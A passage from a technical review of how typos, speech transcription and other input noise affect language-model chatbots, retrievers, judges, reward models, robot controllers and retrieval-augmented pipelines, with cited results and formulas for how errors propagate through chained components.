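| Alpaca-7B | fine-tuned Llama | 7.8 | 6.7 | 25.5 |
| Beaver-7B | Alpaca with RLHF | 11.0 | 9.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2-7B | base model | 4.9 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2-chat-7B | fine-tuned, with RLHF | 5.4 | 3.5 | 20.7 |

On average, Beaver was modestly less robust than its base model, Llama 2-chat was very slightly less robust, and Alpaca was no less robust. All three fine-tuned models lost less performance than their base models under light misspelling. Beaver and Llama 2-chat lost more only under heavier misspelling.

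Percentage drops are also a questionable way to compare reward scores. Reward models learn from comparisons, which stay the same if every score is lowered by the same amount. Under the heaviest misspelling, Llama's score fell from 22.6 to 15.7 and Beaver's from 43.2 to 28.4, drops of 31% and 34%. If every score were 10 points lower, the drops would be 55% and 45%, and Llama would look like the less robust model. Beaver's answers to badly misspelled questions still scored higher than Llama's answers to clean ones.

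The reward model received the misspelled question along with the answer, so part of the drop may come from the typos' effect on the reward model itself. But some failures clearly came from the chatbots. When asked "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?", Beaver described a village in Serbia. Fine-tuning made Llama 2 more robust on a separate harmlessness score, cutting the average drop from 6.2% to 0.3%.

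TREvaL is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning generally reduces robustness. It also tested chatbots, which still output text, rather than components with a new kind of output.

### What a typo does to a search

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested eight retrievers that turn each text into a single vector. A retriever of this kind computes the passages' vectors in advance and ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the query's. It splits the query into tokens, passes them through its layers and derives the query's vector from their final states. Retrievers built on BERT usually average the states or take the state of a special first token. Most of those built on large language models take the state of the last token, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole query. A typo changes the tokens of one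 word and can change the states of all the tokens after it, including the last.

Earlier work by Zhuang and Zuccon, which Li and colleagues review, had already found that BERT-based retrievers were sensitive to misspellings. To see whether newer retrievers coped better, Li and colleagues misspelled one keyword of at least four letters in each query. They scored the first ten results with nDCG@10, which gives more credit when relevant passages rank higher. If only one passage is relevant and it appears at position *r*, the score is

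1 / log₂(*r* + 1),

or 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and zero for anything lower. The table gives results on MS MARCO, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Retriever | Type | Clean score | Loss from one misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (2022) | BERT-style | 40.7 | about 42% |
| BGE-M3 (2024) | BERT-style | 38.4 | about 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE | large language model | 43.7 to 46.0 | 6 to 12% |
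| DIVER | large language model, trained for reasoning | 31.4 | about 27% |
| ReasonEmbed | large language model, trained for reasoning | 32.3 | about 27% |

The general-purpose retrievers built on large language models lost much less than Contriever, so they seem to inherit at least some of the models' tolerance to noise. But a loss of 6 to 12% from a single typo is substantial. MS MARCO queries average six words, which leaves little context for recovering a misspelled keyword.

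A rough comparison suggests that the retriever is less tolerant of typos than the chatbot. On Natural Questions, whose queries average nine words, misspelling one keyword lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever's score by 10.1%. The Qwen3 chatbot of the same size lost about 11% of its accuracy in tests by Romanou and colleagues, but in those tests each word had a 50% chance of being selected for typos. The comparison is inconclusive because exam questions are longer than search queries and a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. A better experiment would give both models the same misspelled queries and have the retriever find the relevant passage and the chatbot answer the question.

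ReasonEmbed provides clearer evidence that the later training matters. It and the general-purpose Qwen3 retriever both start from Qwen3 and have 8 billion parameters, but ReasonEmbed lost about 27% on MS MARCO, compared with at most 12% for the general-purpose retriever. ReasonEmbed's developers trained it for long, difficult queries, so short web searches may have been unfamiliar to it even without typos. Size also matters. The Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters lost 17.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 10.1% for the largest.

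Li and colleagues also found that typos cost retrievers more performance when their document vectors all pointed in similar directions. The correlation was about 0.9 on both MS MARCO and Natural Questions, though across only seven retrievers. To test whether this similarity caused the losses, they trained a small Qwen3 retriever to spread its vectors out. The average similarity between documents in a financial collection fell from 0.80 to 0.14, but robustness did not consistently improve.

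This may be because a large part shared by two document vectors cancels in *d*₁ − *d*₂, so it has no effect on which document ranks first. Crowded vectors may therefore be a sign of some other weakness in a retriever's training rather than a weakness in themselves.

Replacing a word with a synonym harmed the better retrievers more than a typo did. On MS MARCO, synonym replacement lowered the scores of all eight retrievers by 22 to 27%. A synonym has no misspelling for the retriever to correct, and an imperfect one can change the query's meaning. For example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" became "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

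*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) found larger differences between retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions. Replacing one to three words per query with synonyms lowered the score of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning, from 24.1 to 18.7, but raised GTE-Qwen2's from 23.3 to 24.5. Adding one or two unrelated tokens lowered ReasonIR's score to 19.8. BRIGHT queries average more than 90 words in every subject, so it is surprising that such small changes lowered ReasonIR's score by about a fifth. BGE, a much smaller retriever, lost only 1 to 2%. These results need a second test before anyone generalises from them.

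### Judges that use only a prompt

Some graders are ordinary chatbots with a prompt that tells them how to judge a text. Since nobody has retrained them or changed their output, they should keep most of their tolerance of noise, and the strongest ones do. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four such judges 3,822 responses to questions designed to invite stereotypes. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks which of them lacked stamina. Each judge had to decide whether a response sided with one person, sided with the other or stayed neutral.

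With typos in 30% of the words, 1.2% of the verdicts changed for Gemma-4-12B, 1.7% for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Qwen3-8B and 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the text also had informal spelling and missing punctuation, the rates rose to between 1.8% and 12.3%. The three open models used deterministic decoding, so noise must have caused their changes. Some of GPT-5.4's changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

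Even a low flip rate can distort a measurement if most of the flips go in the same direction. At realistic noise levels, neutral verdicts turned into biased ones up to 120 times as often as the reverse, though the imbalance was smaller in the more robust judges. Gains and losses often cancelled out in the tests of irrelevant text, but here most of the errors add up. Llama judged 55.3% of the clean responses neutral, and its flips could lower that share to as little as 44.6%. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to recognise neutrality, whereas one surviving fragment, such as a name, can make a passage look biased.

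Judges are less stable when they score on a scale. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, changed the layout, length or wording of texts that four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded. The judges were fairly reliable on yes-or-no decisions about safety but less so when scoring school essays from 1 to 6. After paraphrasing, Gemini gave the expected essay score only 40% of the time. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 25 judges. When the experimenters reworded the judges' instructions, the verdicts were least consistent on the task that used a scale. Slight shifts in a judge's assessment due to noise could explain this, since a six-point scale has five boundaries and a yes-or-no decision has only one.

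Dev and colleagues found that extra spaces and blank lines generally did more harm than paraphrases, and inferred that typos would too, but didn't test them. They used only 10 to 16 examples per benchmark, so a single essay could move a score by 10 points.

### Reward models

Reward models get more specialized training than prompted judges, and their tolerance of noise varies more. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the best reward models of the time on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A model was correct if it scored the better response higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The study altered the prompt, the responses or both in 28 ways, some of them meant to mislead. It compared rankings rather than scores because a misspelled response may deserve a lower score, but similar damage to both responses should leave the better one ahead.

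The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models. For the typos, a program replaced one letter in 30% of the words with a letter from a neighbouring key. For the speech test, one program read the text aloud and another transcribed it.

| Reward model | Clean | Typos | One word deleted | Paraphrase | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 92 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 91 | 87 | 89 | 75 | 77 |
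| InternLM2, 20B | 88 | 82 | 86 | 80 | 75 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 83 | 66 | 79 | 68 | 71 |
| QRM, 8B | 75 | 81 | 76 | 65 | 72 |

Typos lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by only 2 points but the 27-billion-parameter model's by 17, about half of its advantage over guessing. QRM scored higher with typos than without them. Across all ten models, these typos lowered scores by about 5 points on average, and a reward model's size was a poor predictor of how well it tolerated them.

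Four of these five models lost more from paraphrases than from typos, although a paraphrase contains no damaged words. One possible reason is that a chatbot wrote the paraphrases, and a few may have changed which response was better. Reward models may also learn to rely on superficial features of the wording. For example, the better answers to the mathematics questions always gave the result in one format and the worse answers in another. Swapping the formats lowered one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, even though the mathematics was the same.

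Spoken input harmed four of the five models more than typos did. In one test item, "Dolphin and shark" was transcribed as "Dolphin in Shark", which contains no misspelling to correct.

Training can also make a reward model more robust. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the responses in their training data and trained a model to minimise the average of

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))²,

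where *s* is the correct score, *y′* is the paraphrase and α sets how much consistency counts. The first term rewards accurate scores, and the second penalises different scores for the same meaning. On ordinary conversations, accuracy on altered text rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The model had practised only on paraphrases, but its average loss from all the other changes fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points.

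*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning can improve a judge, but it measured how consistent the verdicts were rather than how well the judge tolerated typos. So the effect of further training depends on what the training rewards.

### Robot controllers

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images, a written instruction and, in many designs, readings of the robot's own position. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven of these models on 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths and reported

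retained performance = success rate with the disturbance / success rate without it.

On average, the models retained 56.4% of their performance when the language changed and 73.8% when the environment changed.

The language figure averages four kinds of change, of which typos are only one: synonyms, missing details, extra clauses and character errors. Missing details can make a task ambiguous. If the instruction no longer says that the bowl is next to the ramekin, the robot may not be able to tell which bowl to pick up. The environment figure covers extra objects and changes in weight and friction. The disturbances' strengths aren't on a common scale, so the two averages don't show that robots cope better with a changed environment than with changed language.

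The results for typos alone are more useful. The table gives the success rates (%) of the five models with complete figures, by the share of characters altered. For comparison, it also includes a very mild disturbance, JPEG compression of the camera image at quality 90.

| Model | Clean | Mild compression | Typos, 3% | Typos, 10% | Typos, 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 57.5 |
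| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 44.0 | 24.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

Typos in 3% of characters, roughly the rate of ordinary human typing, appear to lower these models' success rates by 26 to 34 points. But success also fell by 22 to 34 points with compression that a person would barely notice. It seems unlikely that all five models are so sensitive to both. Something else about the disturbed runs may have lowered success, such as a difference in how the test program ran them. The results for extra objects are also odd, since π0.5 succeeded more often with five extra objects (93%) than with one (75.5%).

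Comparing typos with mild compression, rather than with the clean runs, removes any loss that the disturbed runs share. In this comparison, 3% typos lower success by at most 3.5 points, and UniVLA's success is 2 points higher. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so differences this small could easily be chance. At 24%, which damages about three quarters of five-letter words, success is 12 to 40 points lower with typos than with compression. The controllers therefore seem to tolerate ordinary typing errors but not heavy noise, and TBD-VLA is by far the most fragile.

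Extra text can harm a robot controller far more than typos do, even though filler words barely affect most chatbots. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 58% of the time with the heaviest typos, but adding a single distracting clause to the intact instruction cut its success rate to 0.5%. The same change cut AVA-VLA's success rate to 1.5%, while the other five models kept about 60% to 73% of their clean performance.

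## What the robustness of the parts guarantees about the whole

In the simplest pipeline, a first component *g* turns the input *x* into an intermediate result, and a second component *f* turns that result into the final output. The whole system is then

*h*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

In a spoken help service, *g* could be the speech recogniser and *f* a language model that answers from the transcript. Suppose for the moment that both components are deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.

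### If the first component's output stays the same

Let *x′* be a noisy version of *x*. If *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*), then *f* receives the same thing in both cases, so

*h*(*x′*) = *f*(*g*(*x′*)) = *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*).

Maloyan (2026) proves this as a worst-case lemma in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. If no perturbation of a given size can change *g*'s output for some input, none can change the system's output for that input.

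The same argument works for random noise. Whenever the noise leaves *g*'s output unchanged, it also leaves *h*'s output unchanged, so

P(*h* unchanged) ≥ P(*g* unchanged).

The system can be more stable than its first component, because *f* may give the same output for two different intermediate results. For example, if the recogniser writes "colour" in one run and "color" in the other, the answer will probably be the same. *f* always gives the same output when the intermediate results are identical.

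A robust second component does not guarantee a robust system. Suppose a language model answers correctly however many typos its documents contain. If a typo in the query makes the retriever return a different page, the model receives a different text rather than the same text with typos, so its tolerance of typos doesn't help.

When *f* chooses its words partly at random, two runs can give different answers even if *g*'s output stays the same, although the probability of each answer is unchanged. If *f*'s output returns to *g* in a loop, *g* has more than one input and the lemma's proof no longer applies.

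### Why the guarantee is usually weak

The inequality is most useful when the first component produces a label. Ryu and colleagues found that typos in 30% of the words changed 1.2% of Gemma-4-12B's verdicts on bias. A deterministic program that used only one verdict would therefore give the same output at least 98.8% of the time.

Free-text output seldom stays identical when the input contains errors. *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (Anastasopoulos, 2019) used a leading translation system of the time to translate about 218,500 English sentences, most of them by language learners, and their human-corrected versions into German. The two translations were identical for only 17.6% of the sentences. The share was about 32% for sentences with one error, 13% for those with two, and 6% for those with three. For a component that processes these translations, the lemma therefore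 guarantees an unchanged output in less than a fifth of cases.

Translation models have since become much more robust, but a robust translator can still change its wording. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) scored translations with COMET, a measure of quality. On clean English-to-German text, GPT-3.5 scored about 4 points higher than an older model trained only on that language pair. Peters and Martins estimated that swapping two letters in every word would lower the older model's score by 74 points and GPT-3.5's by only 4.

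Peters and Martins also translated social media posts and manually cleaned versions of them. The estimated quality of GPT-3.5's translations was only 1.2 points lower for the original posts. But its two sets of German translations scored 87.1 against each other on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences and gives identical texts 100. So some translations had changed, and the lemma guarantees nothing for those, even if they were just as good.

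An unchanged output can also be wrong. A retriever that returned the same page for every query would be perfectly stable and almost useless.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the guarantee is empty. The generator receives the user's question as well as the documents that the retriever *r* found, so the system is

*s*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *r*(*x*)).

This system has the form *f*(*g*(*x*)) only if *g* passes on both the question and the documents, so *g*(*x*) = (*x*, *r*(*x*)). Any typo changes *x* and therefore *g*(*x*), so the probability that *g*(*x*) is unchanged is zero, and the lemma guarantees only that the system's output stays the same with a probability of at least zero. This is so even if the retriever returns the same documents for the noisy question, because the typo still reaches the generator and can mislead it.

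### The chance that a change reaches the output

In a pipeline where *f* receives only *g*'s output, *h* can change only if *g* changes. The system's flip rate is therefore

P(*h* changes) = P(*g* changes) × P(*f*'s output changes, given that *g*'s changed).

For example, if errors in the source text change 82.4% of the translations, and a program that sorts the translations by topic changes its label for 5% of those, the labels change for 4.1% of the sentences. The unstable first component does little harm here because most of the changes don't affect the label. If a steadier first component changed only 10% of its outputs, but half of those changes altered the label, the labels would change for more of the sentences, 5%.

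Software engineers use a similar quantity, the error propagation probability. *Software Architecture Metrics* (2019), a literature review, describes it as the chance that an error in one component passes to another instead of being masked by it. It corresponds to *f*'s probability of changing in the formula above, except that the latter counts harmless changes as well as errors.

The formula is exact, but it uses the probability that a change in *g*'s output changes *f*'s output. A test of *f* alone usually measures how often random typos change *f*'s output instead, and the changes in *g*'s output may look nothing like typos.

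The best reward model tested by Wu and colleagues lost 2 points of accuracy to typos but 10 to speech conversion. Someone who tested it only on typos would therefore have predicted just a fifth of the accuracy it would lose on input from a speech recogniser.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, compared two kinds of failure in a pipeline that works out the value-added tax on a cross-border sale. The task requires five decisions, such as which country's tax applies and at what rate, and Santos divided them among one to five language-model workers. When one worker timed out, the control program ran it again, and accuracy moved by at most 2 points in the versions with several workers. But when Santos replaced one decision with a wrong one in the correct format, supported by a plausible rule, accuracy fell in all of those versions, and it fell most where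 the work was most finely divided. The test used only 40 invented cases, so the exact ranking of the versions is uncertain, but the contrast clearly arose because the control program could detect a missing answer, while a well-formed wrong answer could pass its checks.

A spelling corrector can also introduce errors of its own, so a component meant to remove noise can make the whole system worse. Peters and Martins put a corrector based on the language model mT5 in front of several English-to-French translators. When at least half of the words contained typos, the corrector raised an older model's score by more than 40 points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On Reddit posts, where only about 2% of the English words are misspelled, it lowered the scores of all four translators by at least a point. It improved 29% of the translations by one of them, the language model Tower, and worsened 35%.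 On these posts, the corrector's own mistakes probably did more harm than the few typos would have done.

### When a component magnifies noise

Besides counting how often the output changes, an experimenter can measure how far it moves. Anastasopoulos compared the difference between the two German translations with the difference between the two English sentences:

noise ratio = (100 − BLEU of the two translations) / (100 − BLEU of the two English sentences).

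The translator magnified the noise if the ratio was above 1 and reduced it if the ratio was below 1. The average was about 2.5, so a 10-point difference in the English would typically become a difference of about 25 points in the German. In one example, a single wrong word near the end of the English sentence changed three German words, one of them six words away from where the change belonged.

The ratio was higher for essays by native speakers (3.2) than for those by beginners (2.1), although the native speakers made fewer errors. One likely reason is that the difference between two translations can't exceed 100 points, so a large difference in the English can't grow as much in translation.

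Magnified noise can be harmless. One of the three changed German words was "will" in place of "möchte", and both were acceptable ways to say "want". BLEU counts such a substitution as a difference, so the ratio of 2.5 overstates how much worse the translations became. The ratio also describes only one system from 2018 and one language pair, and later translators are much more robust, so it is a poor guide to current models. The ratio does show that a component can pass on more change than it receives, even when its output is still usable.

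### A bound for a retriever and a generator

Maloyan extends this idea of sensitivity to retrieval-augmented generation, including the direct path from the question to the generator. The bound requires separate measures of distance between questions, between sets of documents, and between answers. It also uses four constants, each of which is a maximum over all possible cases.

| Constant | Largest possible change |
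|---|---|
| K_r | in the documents, per unit of change in the question |
| K_fD | in the answer, per unit of change in the documents, with the question fixed |
| K_fX | in the answer, per unit of change in the question, with the documents fixed |
| K_s | in the whole system's answer, per unit of change in the question |

The bound is

K_s ≤ K_fD·K_r + K_fX.

The proof starts from the clean answer, *f*(*x*, *r*(*x*)), and replaces the documents and the question one at a time. Replacing only the documents gives *f*(*x*, *r*(*x′*)), the answer to the clean question using the documents retrieved for the noisy one. The documents change by at most K_r times the change in the question, so the answer changes by at most K_fD·K_r times the change in the question. Replacing the question as well gives the noisy answer, *f*(*x′*, *r*(*x′*)), and changes the answer by at most a further K_fX times the change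 in the question. By the triangle inequality, the total change in the answer is at most the sum of these two changes.

The product K_fD·K_r explains why two moderately sensitive components can make a very sensitive system. If a typo can move the documents by 2 units, and each unit can move the answer by 3, the typo can move the answer by 6 through the documents alone.

The constants are hard to quantify, and the first difficulty is choosing the distances. Maloyan suggests the Jaccard distance for documents, which is 1 minus the fraction of all the distinct documents in two sets that appear in both. If a typo replaces one document out of five, the distance is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33, whether the new document is nearly identical to the old one or about an unrelated subject. Distances between vectors can reflect meaning, but a small distance doesn't guarantee the same answer.

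The constants for a neural network also usually can't be calculated, only estimated, and with estimated constants the formula no longer guarantees anything. An experimenter can take many pairs of similar questions, divide the change in the documents by the change in the question for each pair, and use the largest ratio as an estimate of K_r. But an untested pair may have a larger ratio, so the estimate can be too low. Maloyan also suggests using the 99th percentile, which is less sensitive to outliers but doesn't cover even all the pairs in the sample.

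For answers that are either the same or different, the bound is uninformative even with the true constants. Suppose the distance between questions is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and the distance between answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If the system answers two questions differently, at least one of the edits between them must change the answer, so K_s is at least 1. A bound of 1 or more means only that one typo may change the answer, which is true of every system that gives more than one answer.

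The proof is more useful as a design for an experiment. An experimenter can run its intermediate step, *f*(*x*, *r*(*x′*)), by giving the generator the clean question and the documents retrieved for the noisy one. The opposite combination, *f*(*x′*, *r*(*x*)), pairs the noisy question with the documents retrieved for the clean one. Comparing both with the fully clean and fully noisy systems shows how much of the harm comes from worse documents and how much from the generator handling the noisy question poorly.

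### When retrieval gets worse

Accuracy is easier to work with than distances. Let *q* be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right document, *a* the generator's accuracy when it has that document, and *b* its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

system accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose the generator scores 85% with the right document and 30% without it, and typos reduce the retriever's success from 80% to 60%.

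| | Right document found | Not found | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 74% |
| Typos | 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 63% |

The system loses 11 points even though the generator's accuracy in each situation is unchanged. A test of the generator with typos in the question and the right document supplied would have shown no loss. If typos also lowered the generator's accuracy by 5 points in both situations, the system's accuracy would fall to 58%.

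The loss through retrieval is the fall in *q* multiplied by the difference between *a* and *b*, here 20 × 0.55 = 11 points. A generator that can answer most questions without the right document therefore depends less on the retriever. If it scored 60% without that document, it would lose only 5 points.

The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same when typos change which questions have the right document. If they don't, the actual loss may be smaller or larger. If the questions that lose their document were hard ones, which the generator answered correctly only 70% of the time with the document, the loss would be 20 × 0.40, or 8 points instead of 11. But if the misspelt query retrieves a convincing page on the wrong subject, accuracy on those questions could fall below 30%, and the loss would be larger.

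### Small losses in a long chain

A small loss in each component can become a large loss in a system with many components. If each step in a chain succeeds with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and a single failure ruins the result, then a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Failure rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
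| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 5% |

If noise raises the failure rate of each step from 2% to 3%, the success rate of a 20-step chain falls from about 67% to 54%. A component that loses one percentage point might look robust when tested alone, and a small test might not detect the loss.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a chain can be before its success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

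length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 34 steps when each step fails 2% of the time, and about 23, a third fewer, when each fails 3% of the time.

Maloyan writes the formula in terms of failure, as 1 − (1 − *V*)^*d* for *d* components that each fail with probability *V*. If later components can sometimes repair earlier errors, the formula gives only an upper limit on the chain's failure rate. It also assumes that components fail independently, but those that process the same input may well fail together.

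### Testing the independence assumption

Rayner, Carter and colleagues tested this assumption in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994), using a system that translated spoken English questions about air travel into Swedish. They divided its work into four stages: recognising the speech, analysing the sentence, analysing it again with a faster, specialised grammar, and producing the translation. Whenever they could, they corrected a stage's error by hand and restarted the system from that point to see how the later stages would have handled the sentence.

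The table gives the error rates in percent for 1,001 sentences.

| Stage | All usable sentences | No earlier error | Earlier error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 21.2 | – | – |
| Analysis | 16.0 | 10.5 | 36.3 |
| Specialised grammar | 10.3 | 7.5 | 25.2 |
| Translation | 21.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 |

Even when given a correct transcript, the analysis stage was about 3.5 times as likely to fail on sentences the recogniser had got wrong as on those it had got right. The same sentences tended to be hard for every stage.

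If the four stages failed independently, multiplying their overall success rates would predict that the system fails on 53.5% of sentences. It failed on 46.2%, so the prediction was 16% too high. Rayner and colleagues thought the components had all learned from, or been designed around, similar data, so that an unusual sentence was hard for all of them. They considered this more likely than an explanation based on sentence length. Long sentences are hard both to recognise and to analyse, but the overestimate rose to 19% when they kept only sentences of up to ten words.

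Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the system's success rate if each stage is measured only on sentences with no earlier error. Those rates are 78.8%, 89.5%, 92.5% and 82.5%, and their product is 53.8%, the system's success rate. This always holds because the probability that every stage succeeds is the product of each stage's probability of success given that all earlier stages succeeded. Testing a stage in isolation gives a different rate because the test includes hard inputs that would have failed at an earlier stage.

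Language models show the same pattern of shared difficulty. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) asked eight model configurations to judge whether each of 20 chatbot responses was unsafe, and repeated every question 100 times. For any one response, the answers of two configurations were almost uncorrelated (−0.10 to 0.15). Across all the responses, the correlations reached 0.69 because some responses were hard for several configurations.

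When a pipeline uses one model for several steps, those steps may have especially similar weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. However, its main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail together.

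Shared difficulty raises the success rate of a chain, but it doesn't always reduce the harm from noise. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with no failures, and the other half are hard, with a failure rate of 4% per step. The average failure rate is 2% per step, but a 20-step chain succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 67% if failures were independent. If noise raises the average to 3% by affecting only the hard tasks, success falls to about 65%, a loss of 8 points, compared with 12 under independence. If it instead adds one percentage point to the failure rate of both kinds of task, success falls to about 59%, a loss of 13 points. The 1994 study measured how often the system failed, not how much noise increased its failures, so it can't show which case is typical.

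Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look better than it is. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on ten linked judgements about possible bias in a medical trial. Raising each model's average accuracy to the tenth power predicted that Qwen3 32B would get all ten right in 11.9% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.4%. The actual figures were 8.8% and 89.0%. Part of the difference may come from using an average. If some judgements are harder than others, the product of their separate accuracies is always lower than the average raised to the tenth power, even if the errors are independent.

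A model's accuracy can also change along the chain. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of those tested, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, completed 15 steps without a mistake less than half the time. With a 1% failure rate at every step, it would have done so 86% of the time. The models also made more mistakes when the experimenters planted errors in the earlier answers, though reasoning models largely avoided this effect.

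*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, with no reliable way to predict which. An average failure rate per step would describe such a system poorly.

### Checks between steps

Many systems check each step and repeat it if the result looks wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive a guarantee for such a chain that doesn't require the steps to be independent. Suppose that, as long as everything so far is correct, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the results it accepts are wrong. If each of *N* steps allows up to *R* attempts, then

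P(all steps correct) ≥ [(1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α)]^*N*.

More attempts make it less likely that a step runs out of tries, but do not change α. In a 20-step chain where the check rejects half of all attempts and each step allows 12, the guaranteed success rate is about 96% if 0.2% of the accepted results are wrong. If 2% are wrong, the rate is 66%, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 67%.

The effect of noise on such a chain therefore depends on whether the check can detect the errors it causes. If a typo makes a step produce an incomplete record, the system can usually try again with some extra computation. If the typo leads to a complete and plausible record about the wrong product, that record may pass the check, and every later step will then use it.

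## Question answering over documents: typos, speech and scanned pages

A typo in a question reaches both the retriever and the generator of a retrieval-augmented system. Suppose someone types "Whixh metal is liqyid at room temperature?" The retriever searches with those words, and the generator then receives the misspelled question along with the passages found. If one of the passages is about mercury, it probably contains "metal" and "liquid" spelled correctly, which can help the generator work out what "liqyid" means. If the retriever returns the wrong passages, the generator has to answer the misspelled question from memory.

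### Typos in the question

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the retriever and the generator separately and then together. They used questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one passage) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). A program made five noisy versions of each question by imitating slips to neighbouring keys in 10% or 25% of the words. It skipped a list of very common words, so the typos fell on the words that a search depends on most.

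Two of the four retrievers, BGE and Contriever, compare vectors. The other two are versions of BM25, a keyword method that scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. One version searches only the passages' text, and the other also searches their titles. The three generators are Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so pairing each retriever with each generator gives 12 possible pipelines.

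Perçin and colleagues tested the generators alone, first by having them answer from memory and then by giving them only the correct passages. Typos greatly harmed answers from memory. With the correct passages, the generators mostly recovered, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. Testing a generator without documents therefore exaggerates how much typos harm it in a system whose retriever works well.

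The retrievers did not recover in this way. The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant passages that appeared among the first five results.

| Questions | Retriever | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE (vectors) | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions | BM25, text only | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA | BGE (vectors) | 71.8 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
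| HotpotQA | BM25, text only | 60.8 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| BioASQ | BGE (vectors) | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ | BM25, text only | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Perçin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that keyword search withstands typos better than vector search. BM25, the keyword method, lost fewer points than BGE, the vector method, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. But BM25's clean score on Natural Questions was far lower, and typos in 10% of the words lowered it by 28%, compared with 23% for BGE. On BioASQ, BM25 lost more both in points and as a share of its clean score. It kept a larger share of its score than BGE only on HotpotQA, and the difference was small.

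Keyword search was clearly worse than vector search at handling superfluous words. When GPT-4o padded the BioASQ questions with redundant background, BM25's recall fell from 45.2% to 25.0%, a larger drop than typos in a quarter of the words caused. BGE's recall fell only from 36.1% to 33.0%. BM25 searches for every added word, while a vector for the whole question changes less if the topic stays the same.

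In the full pipelines, the effect of typos on accuracy mostly followed their effect on the retriever. Perçin and colleagues measured how much the typos in each question changed the retriever's recall, the generator's answer when tested alone, and the whole system's answer, then correlated the changes in each part with the changes in the system. On Natural Questions, the correlation for the retriever was between 0.34 and 0.47 in all 12 pipelines. The correlation for the generator was at most 0.19 when the generator answered from memory and at most 0.06 when it had the correct passages. The retriever also had the highest correlation in every pipeline on BioASQ, at 0.21 to 0.38.

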